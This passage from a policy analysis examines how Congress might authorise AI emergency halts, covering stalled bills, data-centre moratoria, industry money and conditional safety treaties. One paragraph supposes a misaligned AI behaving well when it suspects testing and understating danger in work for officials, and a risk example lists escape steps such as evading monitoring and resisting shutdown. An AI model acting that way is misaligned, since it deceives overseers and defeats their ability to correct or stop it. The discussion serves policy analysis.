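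Roll Call reported in mid-September that several bipartisan AI safety bills had been introduced in Congress, but none seemed to have enough support to pass. Members disagreed about both the danger and how to regulate AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal rule. Republicans wanted the industry involved in writing any standard. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that week's policy lunch.

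A few months of delay before an election is weak evidence that the narrower goal will fail. The House narrowly defeated Armey's base-closure plan in 1987, and Congress passed a revised version the next year. The AI bills also go further than a bill to set up a commission would, since they define dangerous incidents, set fines and change the powers of the states. A bill that only created a commission and told it what evidence to look for would give members less to disagree about. In December Whitesides, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Don Beyer were starting a House caucus on AI safety, whose members could draft such a bill.

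The narrower goal would also achieve much less than Sanders wants. A commission with this mandate could withdraw one model after a failed test or halt one training run. It could not pause the whole industry, because a general pause would rest on a forecast of what future systems might do, not on evidence about a particular model. Lawmakers who back the commission because they trust it to act only in rare cases would have good reason to deny it the power to order a general pause.

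### Keeping the danger in doubt

Because the vote depends on how dangerous members believe AI is, anyone who wants to block an enabling vote doesn't need to prove that AI is safe. In the example, a member who puts the danger at 6 percent supports the halt, and one who puts it at 4 percent opposes it, so lowering a few members' estimates by two percentage points could decide the result. Opponents could also argue that the halt is badly timed or would be ineffective, and a member who still believes in the danger might then vote no.

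This is an inference from how the procedure works, not a report of something that has happened to an AI bill. The method has a well-known precedent in the tobacco industry, which delayed regulation for decades by funding research and publicity that made the harm of smoking look unsettled (Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, *Merchants of Doubt*, 2010).

An AI company could easily do the same because it holds most of the evidence about its models. It could publish reassuring tests and withhold worrying ones, or insist that every alarming result needs more study. A political faction could treat belief in the danger as a mark of the other party, making it hard for its own members to admit concern. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, believes that AI companies shape the laws that govern them, partly through political donations, and doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that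 feeds it".

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could make lawmakers doubt the danger just by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, because honest evaluators would then find nothing to report. If officials relied on AI systems to summarise evidence or draft legislation, a misaligned one might also understate the danger in that work. No AI system is known to have done this to prevent a law, and current models may be unable to keep up the deception. But a more capable misaligned system could better hide the evidence that would justify stopping it.

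Doubt is most useful to opponents before Congress votes to create the commission, when they win if Congress does nothing. Once a commission exists, its recommendations would take effect unless Congress disapproved them, so opponents would have to mislead the commissioners or win large majorities in Congress. Someone who wanted to prevent AI emergency measures would therefore do best to keep the first vote from happening.

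A company might also exaggerate the danger to burden its competitors, as the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing, and a politician might exaggerate it to win votes. LeCun and many other sceptical researchers have held their views openly and given reasons for them, so it is a mistake to treat every sceptic as part of a campaign. Legislators can't reliably tell sincere doubt from manufactured doubt by asking who benefits from it. They would do better to require companies to give independent testers access to their models and internal records, and Congress could pass that requirement before agreeing on how large the danger is.

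### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | Sanders's proposed pause |
|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Not met: lawmakers disagree about whether the danger is real and near, and about whether a pause would reduce it |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Partly met: few companies train models this large, but their customers would also have to wait for better ones, and the gains depend on a disputed danger |
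| Losers not known in advance | Not met: the limit on computing power identifies the main developers |
| Trusted fact-finders | Not met: the pause would begin before the new department existed |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Not met: one decision would cover all advanced AI, with no common measure for weighing lost benefits against a chance of extinction |
| Time to deliberate | Partly met: Congress can debate the bill at length, but supporters fear that the danger may arrive first |

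## Who would pay: AI companies, investors and data-centre towns

A halt to advanced AI would cost somebody money, even if every lawmaker agreed that the technology was dangerous. Base closures were easier to accept because most of the cost fell on particular towns. AI's nearest equivalent to a base is the data centre, a building full of chips that train and run models. Each is in a single congressional district, so a list of data centres to shut would look much like a list of bases. However, many towns are now trying to keep data centres out, whereas towns with bases lobbied against losing them.

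### Pauses in New York and Texas

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause the building of large data centres. The pause would last up to a year (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

New York's order is narrower than a ban on data centres. According to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the state's environment department must stop processing certain permits, such as those for air and wetlands, for building or expanding data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. That is about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes use. A project that needs only local approval can probably go ahead. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying how data centres affect energy, water, air and noise, and the order sets no deadline for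 that study.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, reported that the governor had still not decided on it in early September.

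New York had almost no large data centres, so few existing jobs and little existing tax revenue were at risk. The main losers were companies that planned to build there. They had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters.

The governor of Texas, which already had many data centres, also ordered a pause. On September 21, Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits until the grid operator finished an audit (Lopez, 2026, *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits*). *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest of Abbott's escalating efforts to slow data centres before the November election.

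Texas kept issuing data-centre permits after Abbott ordered a pause. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The regulator then suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system (Sundeen, 2026, *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*). By November 18 it was reviewing applications again (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Abbott had lost the election two weeks earlier to Gina Hinojosa, who had also called for a moratorium. An official who orders an AI halt would have the same problem getting every office and automatic system to stop.

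Cities and counties have restricted data centres far more often than states have. In August, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict them. These laws have barely slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Companies were planning about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with local moratoria, but the audit found that only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. The industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027.

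A local ban can also push a data centre into the next county. That satisfies residents who object to the noise, but moving the computers doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### What a town gains from a data centre

Meta's data centre in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how few jobs may be at stake. When Meta announced the $10 billion project in December 2024, it promised at least 500 permanent jobs. By comparison, the closure of McClellan Air Force Base put about 11,000 civilian jobs at risk. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators let the local utility build three gas plants to supply the data centre, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, or more than 4 megawatts for each promised permanent job.

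Tax revenue can matter more to a town than jobs, but states often give some of it away to attract data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Some places still depend on this revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets roughly a third of its tax revenue from them.

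### Blocking a new site and closing a working one

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of them. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres.

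Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 probably exaggerates opposition elsewhere. But polls also show strong opposition. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

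Local people tend to oppose new data centres, whereas they wanted to keep their military bases. A member of Congress who lost a base had to show voters how hard they had fought for it, but one who helps to block a data centre may gain votes. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won.

However, this evidence concerns data centres that nobody has built. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* notes that New York's order covers applications for construction or expansion, so it does not close any working site. A town that rejects a new data centre gives up taxes it has never collected. Once a site is running, the town may have hired teachers or borrowed money, relying on those taxes.

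The November votes are weak evidence that towns would accept the closure of working data centres, because residents who oppose building one may still want to keep it once it is running. Suppose residents value a data centre's jobs and taxes at 10 a year and put its noise and other harms at 12. They will vote against it. If a developer builds it anyway and the town borrows against the taxes, losing them suddenly might do another 5 in harm. Closing the site would then spare the town 12 in harm, but it would lose 15, so the same residents would want to keep it.

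They also do not show support for an AI halt. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. A company could deal with most of these by supplying its own power and installing quieter cooling, without making its AI models any safer.

An AI emergency measure might not close any data centre. If the government stopped one training run, the data centre's owner could use the chips for something else, and the town would keep most of its jobs and tax revenue. The town would suffer if a halt were so long and broad that the owner ran out of other work for the chips, but even then most of the losses would fall outside the town.

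### Who would lose from a national halt

| Group | What a long halt would cost it |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Sales of new models, and much of the value that investors place on the companies |
| Chip makers | Orders for new chips |
| Cloud companies | Income from data centres that they have built or leased |
| Lenders | Interest and repayments, if borrowers could not pay |
| Shareholders | Part of their savings, including pensions |
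| Users | Better models, or current ones if the government withdrew those too |

Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). A halt would not put all of that at risk, because the total includes some items unrelated to AI, and some of the leases run for 30 years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to about $740 billion in total in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

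Leaving chips idle is expensive because they soon go out of date. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent interest to buy chips that will be worthless in five years. Each idle year costs it $2 billion in lost value and $600 million in interest. A halt that covered only training would cost less, since the company could still use the chips to run existing models.

Investors far from a data centre share these risks. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion deal, partly financed with bonds, that gave funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl an 80 percent stake in the Louisiana site. Closing it could cost bondholders across the country far more than it would cost the 500 workers.

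Such borrowing has begun to worry financial regulators. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

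A government halt could prevent those profits, though the Bank was not discussing one. Savers in every district might then lose money, much as Medicare cuts would have hurt doctors and insurers in every district. An order against one model would do far less damage, because most customers could switch to another. As companies borrow more, a general halt will hurt more people, so Congress may find it harder to pass one later.

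### Lobbying and election money

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). By comparison, local governments and groups in southern California spent close to $1 million lobbying the 1995 base-closure commission. But the companies' totals cover lobbying on every issue, not just rules on dangerous models.

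They have spent far more on elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That money came from two networks with opposite aims.

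| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race for Congress | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

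Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections.

Bores, who co-wrote a New York law on AI safety, lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expense in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

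The money's effect is unclear. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, but that may reflect a bad year for Republicans more than anything about AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Yet a super PAC can have influence even when it loses races. Sledge traces the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulations it disliked. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may hesitate to write a similar law.

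Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's spending on Bores shows this is an exaggeration. But much of the money for stronger rules also comes from an AI company, which could withdraw it if the rules began to hurt the company.

### Opposing the procedure itself

A town with a base had limited reason to fight the enabling vote, because it did not know whether its base would be on the list. When the list came out, the threatened towns were a minority, and each was mainly trying to save its own base.

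Few companies build frontier AI models, so those that do would know they were likely targets before Congress voted. They also have customers and investors in every state, so they can pressure many more members of Congress than a single town could. They could therefore fight the creation of any commission, much as the health industry opposed the Medicare board before the board had proposed any cuts.

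Public opinion works against AI companies. A base town and its member of Congress were on the same side, but a member who defends an AI company may now have to explain it to voters who don't want a data centre nearby. This makes the industry easier to beat in an open vote than you would expect from its spending, but companies don't need to win one to delay a bill in committee.

### Why some companies might accept a halt

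AI companies have different interests. Rivals may welcome an order against one developer's model because it sends them customers. A general halt hurts every developer, but it could still suit one that fears the technology and does not want to stop alone.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to stop. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, including the value it places on reducing the danger.

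| | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | +2 | −10 |
| It continues | +6 | 0 |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 0, although both would get 2 if they stopped together. This is a collective dilemma like the one over surplus bases, and a law that binds both developers would solve it. If the companies made an agreement instead, either could abandon it, and it might break antitrust law, which limits deals among competitors.

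The law would help only if each developer valued the added safety more than its lost profits. In the table, the +2 could be a safety gain of 5 minus lost profits of 3. If heavy borrowing raised the loss to 6, stopping together would leave the developer worse off by 1, and it would oppose the law. It would also oppose the law if foreign rivals carried on and reduced the safety gain below 3. Amodei's condition that a pause be truly global fits this reasoning.

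Anthropic has asked Congress for binding rules, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, which is some evidence that a commission could find allies in the industry. But companies risk little by asking for rules before anyone has written them, and the draft bill Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Chip makers have less reason than developers to support a general halt, because they lose orders whichever developer stops. Lenders might prefer a short halt to a disaster that ruined their borrowers, but they would still expect repayment on time.

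### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | Data-centre pauses in New York and Texas |
|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Partly met: many voters wanted fewer new data centres, but mostly because of power, water and noise, not dangerous AI |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Met: the losses fell mainly on companies waiting for permits, while everyone on the grid could benefit |
| Losers not known in advance | Not met: companies had already applied for permits or grid connections |
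| Trusted fact-finders | Partly met: each state ordered a study or audit, but the governor acted before seeing the results |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Met: officials could compare sites by their use of power and water |
| Time to deliberate | Met: delaying a new data centre gave officials time to study its effects |

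## Agreeing in advance to halt AI at a set danger level

Members of Congress could support base closures because they created the commission before they knew which bases would close. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to human survival, has proposed a similar sequence for AI. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments would agree now to halt dangerous training once experts found that AI was close to escaping human control. A government could therefore sign without believing the danger was near, but it would need that belief to support a pause like the one Sanders wants.

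### How the treaty would work

The group set out the idea in TIME in late 2024. At least the United States and China would first sign an agreement. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would then decide how close to losing control of AI was too close. When AI reached that point, each country would halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. Work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, could continue. Developers could also keep working on a more general model if they showed a regulator that the yearly chance of losing control of it was below a set limit. The group suggested 0.002 percent.

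*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed the proposal further. The institutes would examine models above a set limit on computing power at intervals during training. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that its development paused. To catch cheating, governments could trace chips through customs records, look for data centres by satellite and inspect suspicious sites.

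The institutes are separate from AI companies, but they would be less independent than a base-closure commission because they belong to the governments whose companies would have to stop. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. An American body would then judge American models and a Chinese body Chinese ones, as if each state's senators had decided which of its bases were surplus. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

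The treaty also has no equivalent of the disapproval default, under which a base closed if Congress did nothing. If a government ignored the institutes' finding, training would continue.

### Can anyone measure a risk of 0.002 percent?

The group said the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors is a risk of 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. But the US nuclear regulator's goal for severe damage to a reactor core is five times looser, at less than one in 10,000 a year. The group's figure matches a 2008 industry estimate of how often American reactors would suffer such damage, so it describes expected performance, not a limit.

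Losing control of an AI system could also be far worse than damaging a reactor core. If losing control killed everyone, a 0.002 percent yearly chance of it would mean about 160,000 expected deaths a year from a single model.

Even for reactors, such small risks are hard to confirm. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,400 years in total, and 11 had suffered serious core damage. That is one for every 1,300 years of operation, nearly 40 times the rate in the 2008 estimate. Some of the gap may come from older and foreign designs. Operators would need about 150,000 years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below one in 50,000 a year. AI developers have only a few years of experience with advanced models, and each new model may behave differently.

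Engineers get round this problem by dividing an accident into steps and estimating each one. Suppose that people lose control of a model only if it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, gets past their monitoring, obtains computing power elsewhere and resists attempts to shut it down. If each step has a one in 15 chance of happening after the ones before it, the chance of all four is

1/15 × 1/15 × 1/15 × 1/15 ≈ 1/50,000

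If the true chance of each of the four steps in an AI escape is two in 15, the chance of all four is about one in 3,200, or 16 times the limit. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves thousands of times to avoid misjudging these chances, but nobody has comparable records for the steps of an AI escape.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate limits for several AI dangers. For cyberattacks, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. Many of their inputs were illustrative guesses, and even their baseline, the annual harm from cybercrime without AI, ranged from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, which could make a loss of control more likely, they proposed measuring how fast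 AI is progressing and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, rather than estimating harm.

Rough numbers can still help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that estimates are "only as valid as their assumptions" but can show which step of a scenario most needs protection. Identifying that step is much easier than certifying a model as safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree on how likely a loss of control is. An institute could announce a figure of 0.002 percent, but it could not rule out a true figure of 0.2 percent.

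A treaty would work better with a trigger that testers can observe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers in a realistic test. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar idea from the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. An observable trigger is harder to dispute than a probability, but it can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

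### A limit that would apply at once

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the measurement problem by proposing limits that would apply immediately, without a trigger. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in Sanders's bill, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

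Sixteen of these chips running at half their theoretical speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups would pose little danger at first. But the draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight weeks. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though it acknowledges that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

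They considered pausing later, as the conditional treaty would, but rejected the idea because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspections. While governments wait, chips also spread and become harder to track.

Scher and colleagues have the better argument about timing, but they acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Governments would have to accept now that the danger justifies such an agreement, and many do not. The conditional treaty lets them put off that disagreement until there is more evidence, though they may then have much less time to settle it.

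### A rival that does not halt

The value of an AI halt depends on what other countries do, unlike the savings from closing a military base such as Loring. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, they expected a developer elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years unless the halt covered every country.

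Congress could bind every district with one law, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. Each must judge whether the other will comply. Suppose a country gains 10 if both halt but loses 30 if it halts while its rival secretly continues. It should sign only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to comply. If inspectors could detect secret training early enough to cut the loss to 10, anything above 50 percent would be enough. Inspections can therefore make an agreement worthwhile even if they don't catch all cheating in time.

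The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to halt anything. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Berkowitz reported on September 26 that the two countries would start a formal dialogue by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

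In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Such talks may build some trust, but a halt would require each country to let the other check how its chips were being used.

### Whether it is easier to agree before a crisis

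Supporters of the treaty hope that governments will accept a limit more readily before it restricts them. Congress tried this approach on itself in 1985, when it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The law set a limit on the federal deficit for each year, falling to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than a small margin, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from domestic programmes.

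The first cuts, of $11.7 billion in 1986, took full effect. But the limits soon became harder to meet, and in September 1987, two days before the 1988 budget year began, President Reagan signed a law that loosened them. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists the original and revised limits.

| Budget year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 |
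|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | Zero | $64 billion |
| 1993 | None | Zero |

Congress also weakened the cuts. Cuts of $20 billion for 1988 lasted about two months before a budget deal replaced them, and Congress reduced the 1990 cuts from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion (Keith 2004, *Budget Sequesters*). In the three years with automatic cuts, the deficit exceeded its limit by about $60 billion on average.

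For 1991 the law would have required cuts of about a third in the programmes it covered. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead dropped the fixed limits and agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. Gramm later said the purpose had always been to force a compromise, not to make the cuts. By that standard the law partly succeeded, but a threat that takes five years to produce a deal would be little use against a dangerous AI system.

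Congress could have repealed the base-closure law too, but each list of closures hurt only a minority of districts. The automatic cuts would have hurt almost every district, so most members wanted relief at the same time. This suggests that an advance agreement to stop one dangerous model could last, while an agreement to stop the whole industry would face heavy pressure as soon as it took effect.

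The deficit law also shows how people can evade a numerical trigger. Officials based the cuts on a forecast they made in August, so Congress could lower the forecast deficit by delaying payments or selling assets. An AI company could similarly postpone a worrying test or keep a training run just below the limit.

Agreement may be easiest shortly after a frightening but limited incident. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that people may act only after they see concrete harm, which is partly why they want to require companies to report incidents. Four of the five AI bills described earlier followed the June order against Anthropic, though Congress has passed none of them.

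### An illustrative law for one country

A single country could use the same sequence for smaller measures without waiting for a treaty. The law described here is an illustration, and no one has introduced it as a bill.

Suppose Congress passes a law that names one danger, an AI system that is copying itself outside its developer's control or has shown in realistic tests that it can. The law allows the government only to withdraw a named model, halt a named training run or cut off a named system's computing power. A standing panel of seven experts decides whether the evidence fits the definition and which measure to use.

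| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before any emergency | The president appoints the panel with the Senate's consent, and members serve until their successors take office |
| Day 0 | Five of the seven members certify the danger, and the order takes effect at once |
| Day 3 | The panel sends Congress its reasons, with any secret evidence in a classified section |
| Day 10 | The company finishes presenting its reply to the panel and Congress |
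| By day 30 | Each house holds an up-or-down vote on extending the order for six months |
| Day 30 | The order ends unless both houses have approved the extension and the president has signed it |

A cabinet secretary could not use this law to target a company unless the panel certified the danger. The president would have to appoint the panel because Congress cannot give such power to its own officials. Congress tried to do so in the deficit law, which had the head of its auditing office determine the automatic cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act.

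The law would not have covered the June order, because nobody reported that Fable 5 could copy itself and escape. But that case suggests 30 days may often be long enough to fix a problem. Anthropic took 18 days to strengthen its safeguards and regain permission to offer both models, so Congress would not have needed to vote.

### Why the order should expire

The disapproval default suited base closures because the commission finished its investigation before Congress had to respond. An emergency panel would act first and investigate afterwards, so it would make more mistakes. If its orders lasted until Congress passed a law against them, a mistaken order could continue for years, since opponents would probably have to overcome a veto. If orders instead expired after 30 days, a mistaken one would end then unless Congress extended it. Legislators who do not fully trust the panel might therefore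 still vote to create it.

Expiry has a political drawback, however. A member who lost a base could protest loudly while the closure went ahead. Frank Tejeda, who represented San Antonio, admitted that his speech against the 1995 list was probably "a primal scream", according to Mayer's article for the Cato Institute. Under the illustrative law, members would have to vote to keep a shutdown going, and voters could blame them for the result.

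The more serious risk is that Congress deadlocks while the danger lasts. The House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree to an extension. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a necessary extension, the order would lapse about 27 percent of the time. Their decisions would probably be linked, which would lower that figure, but a company opposed to the order would need to persuade only one of the three. Doubt about the evidence would also help the company, because the order would end if Congress did nothing.

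The better rule depends on which mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is still real after 30 days, *D* the harm from letting a necessary order lapse, and *C* the harm from keeping an unnecessary one. Suppose Congress would fail to extend one necessary order in five, and under the disapproval default would fail to cancel four unnecessary orders in five. The average harm from these mistakes is then:

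- 0.2 × *p* × *D* if orders expire
- 0.8 × (1 − *p*) × *C* if they continue unless Congress disapproves

If *p* is 50 percent, expiry is better as long as *D* is less than four times *C*. If the panel acts on weaker evidence and *p* is only 5 percent, expiry is better as long as *D* is less than 76 times *C*. Expiry therefore suits a panel that acts early against a limited danger. It is a poor rule for a danger that could kill millions, because *D* would then be far larger than *C*.

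Congress could reduce the risk of deadlock by writing the law to guarantee a vote in both houses that neither a committee nor a filibuster could block. The law could also pause the 30-day clock while either house is away. An order could have begun and expired during the House's six-week recess before the November elections.

The panel might also renew an order once, for another 30 days, if six of its seven members found that the danger remained. Unlimited renewals would better protect the public if Congress deadlocked, but they would let the panel keep a company shut down indefinitely without a vote in Congress. For the gravest dangers, Congress could reasonably let orders stand unless it votes to disapprove them, and accept that some mistaken orders would last longer.

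### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Illustrative law |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Not met: the United States and China have agreed to talk, but not that a halt may be necessary | Partly met: one narrow danger is easier to agree on than a pause, but Congress has not voted on such a law |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Partly met: a few developers would stop training, but a halt would also hurt investors and customers, and a rival that continued could cancel the gains | Partly met: each order would name one system, but its customers would also lose access |
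| Losers not known in advance | Not met: few countries can train the most advanced models | Not met: few companies build them |
| Trusted fact-finders | Partly met: the institutes know how to test models, but each answers to its own government | Partly met: the panel would be in place before an emergency, but it would still depend on companies for much of its evidence |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Not met: nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to escaping control | Partly met: the law would name one danger and three measures, but realistic tests are hard to design |
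| Time to deliberate | Partly met: governments could negotiate now, but might have to halt training at short notice | Partly met: the order would come first, with up to 30 days for review before Congress had to decide |
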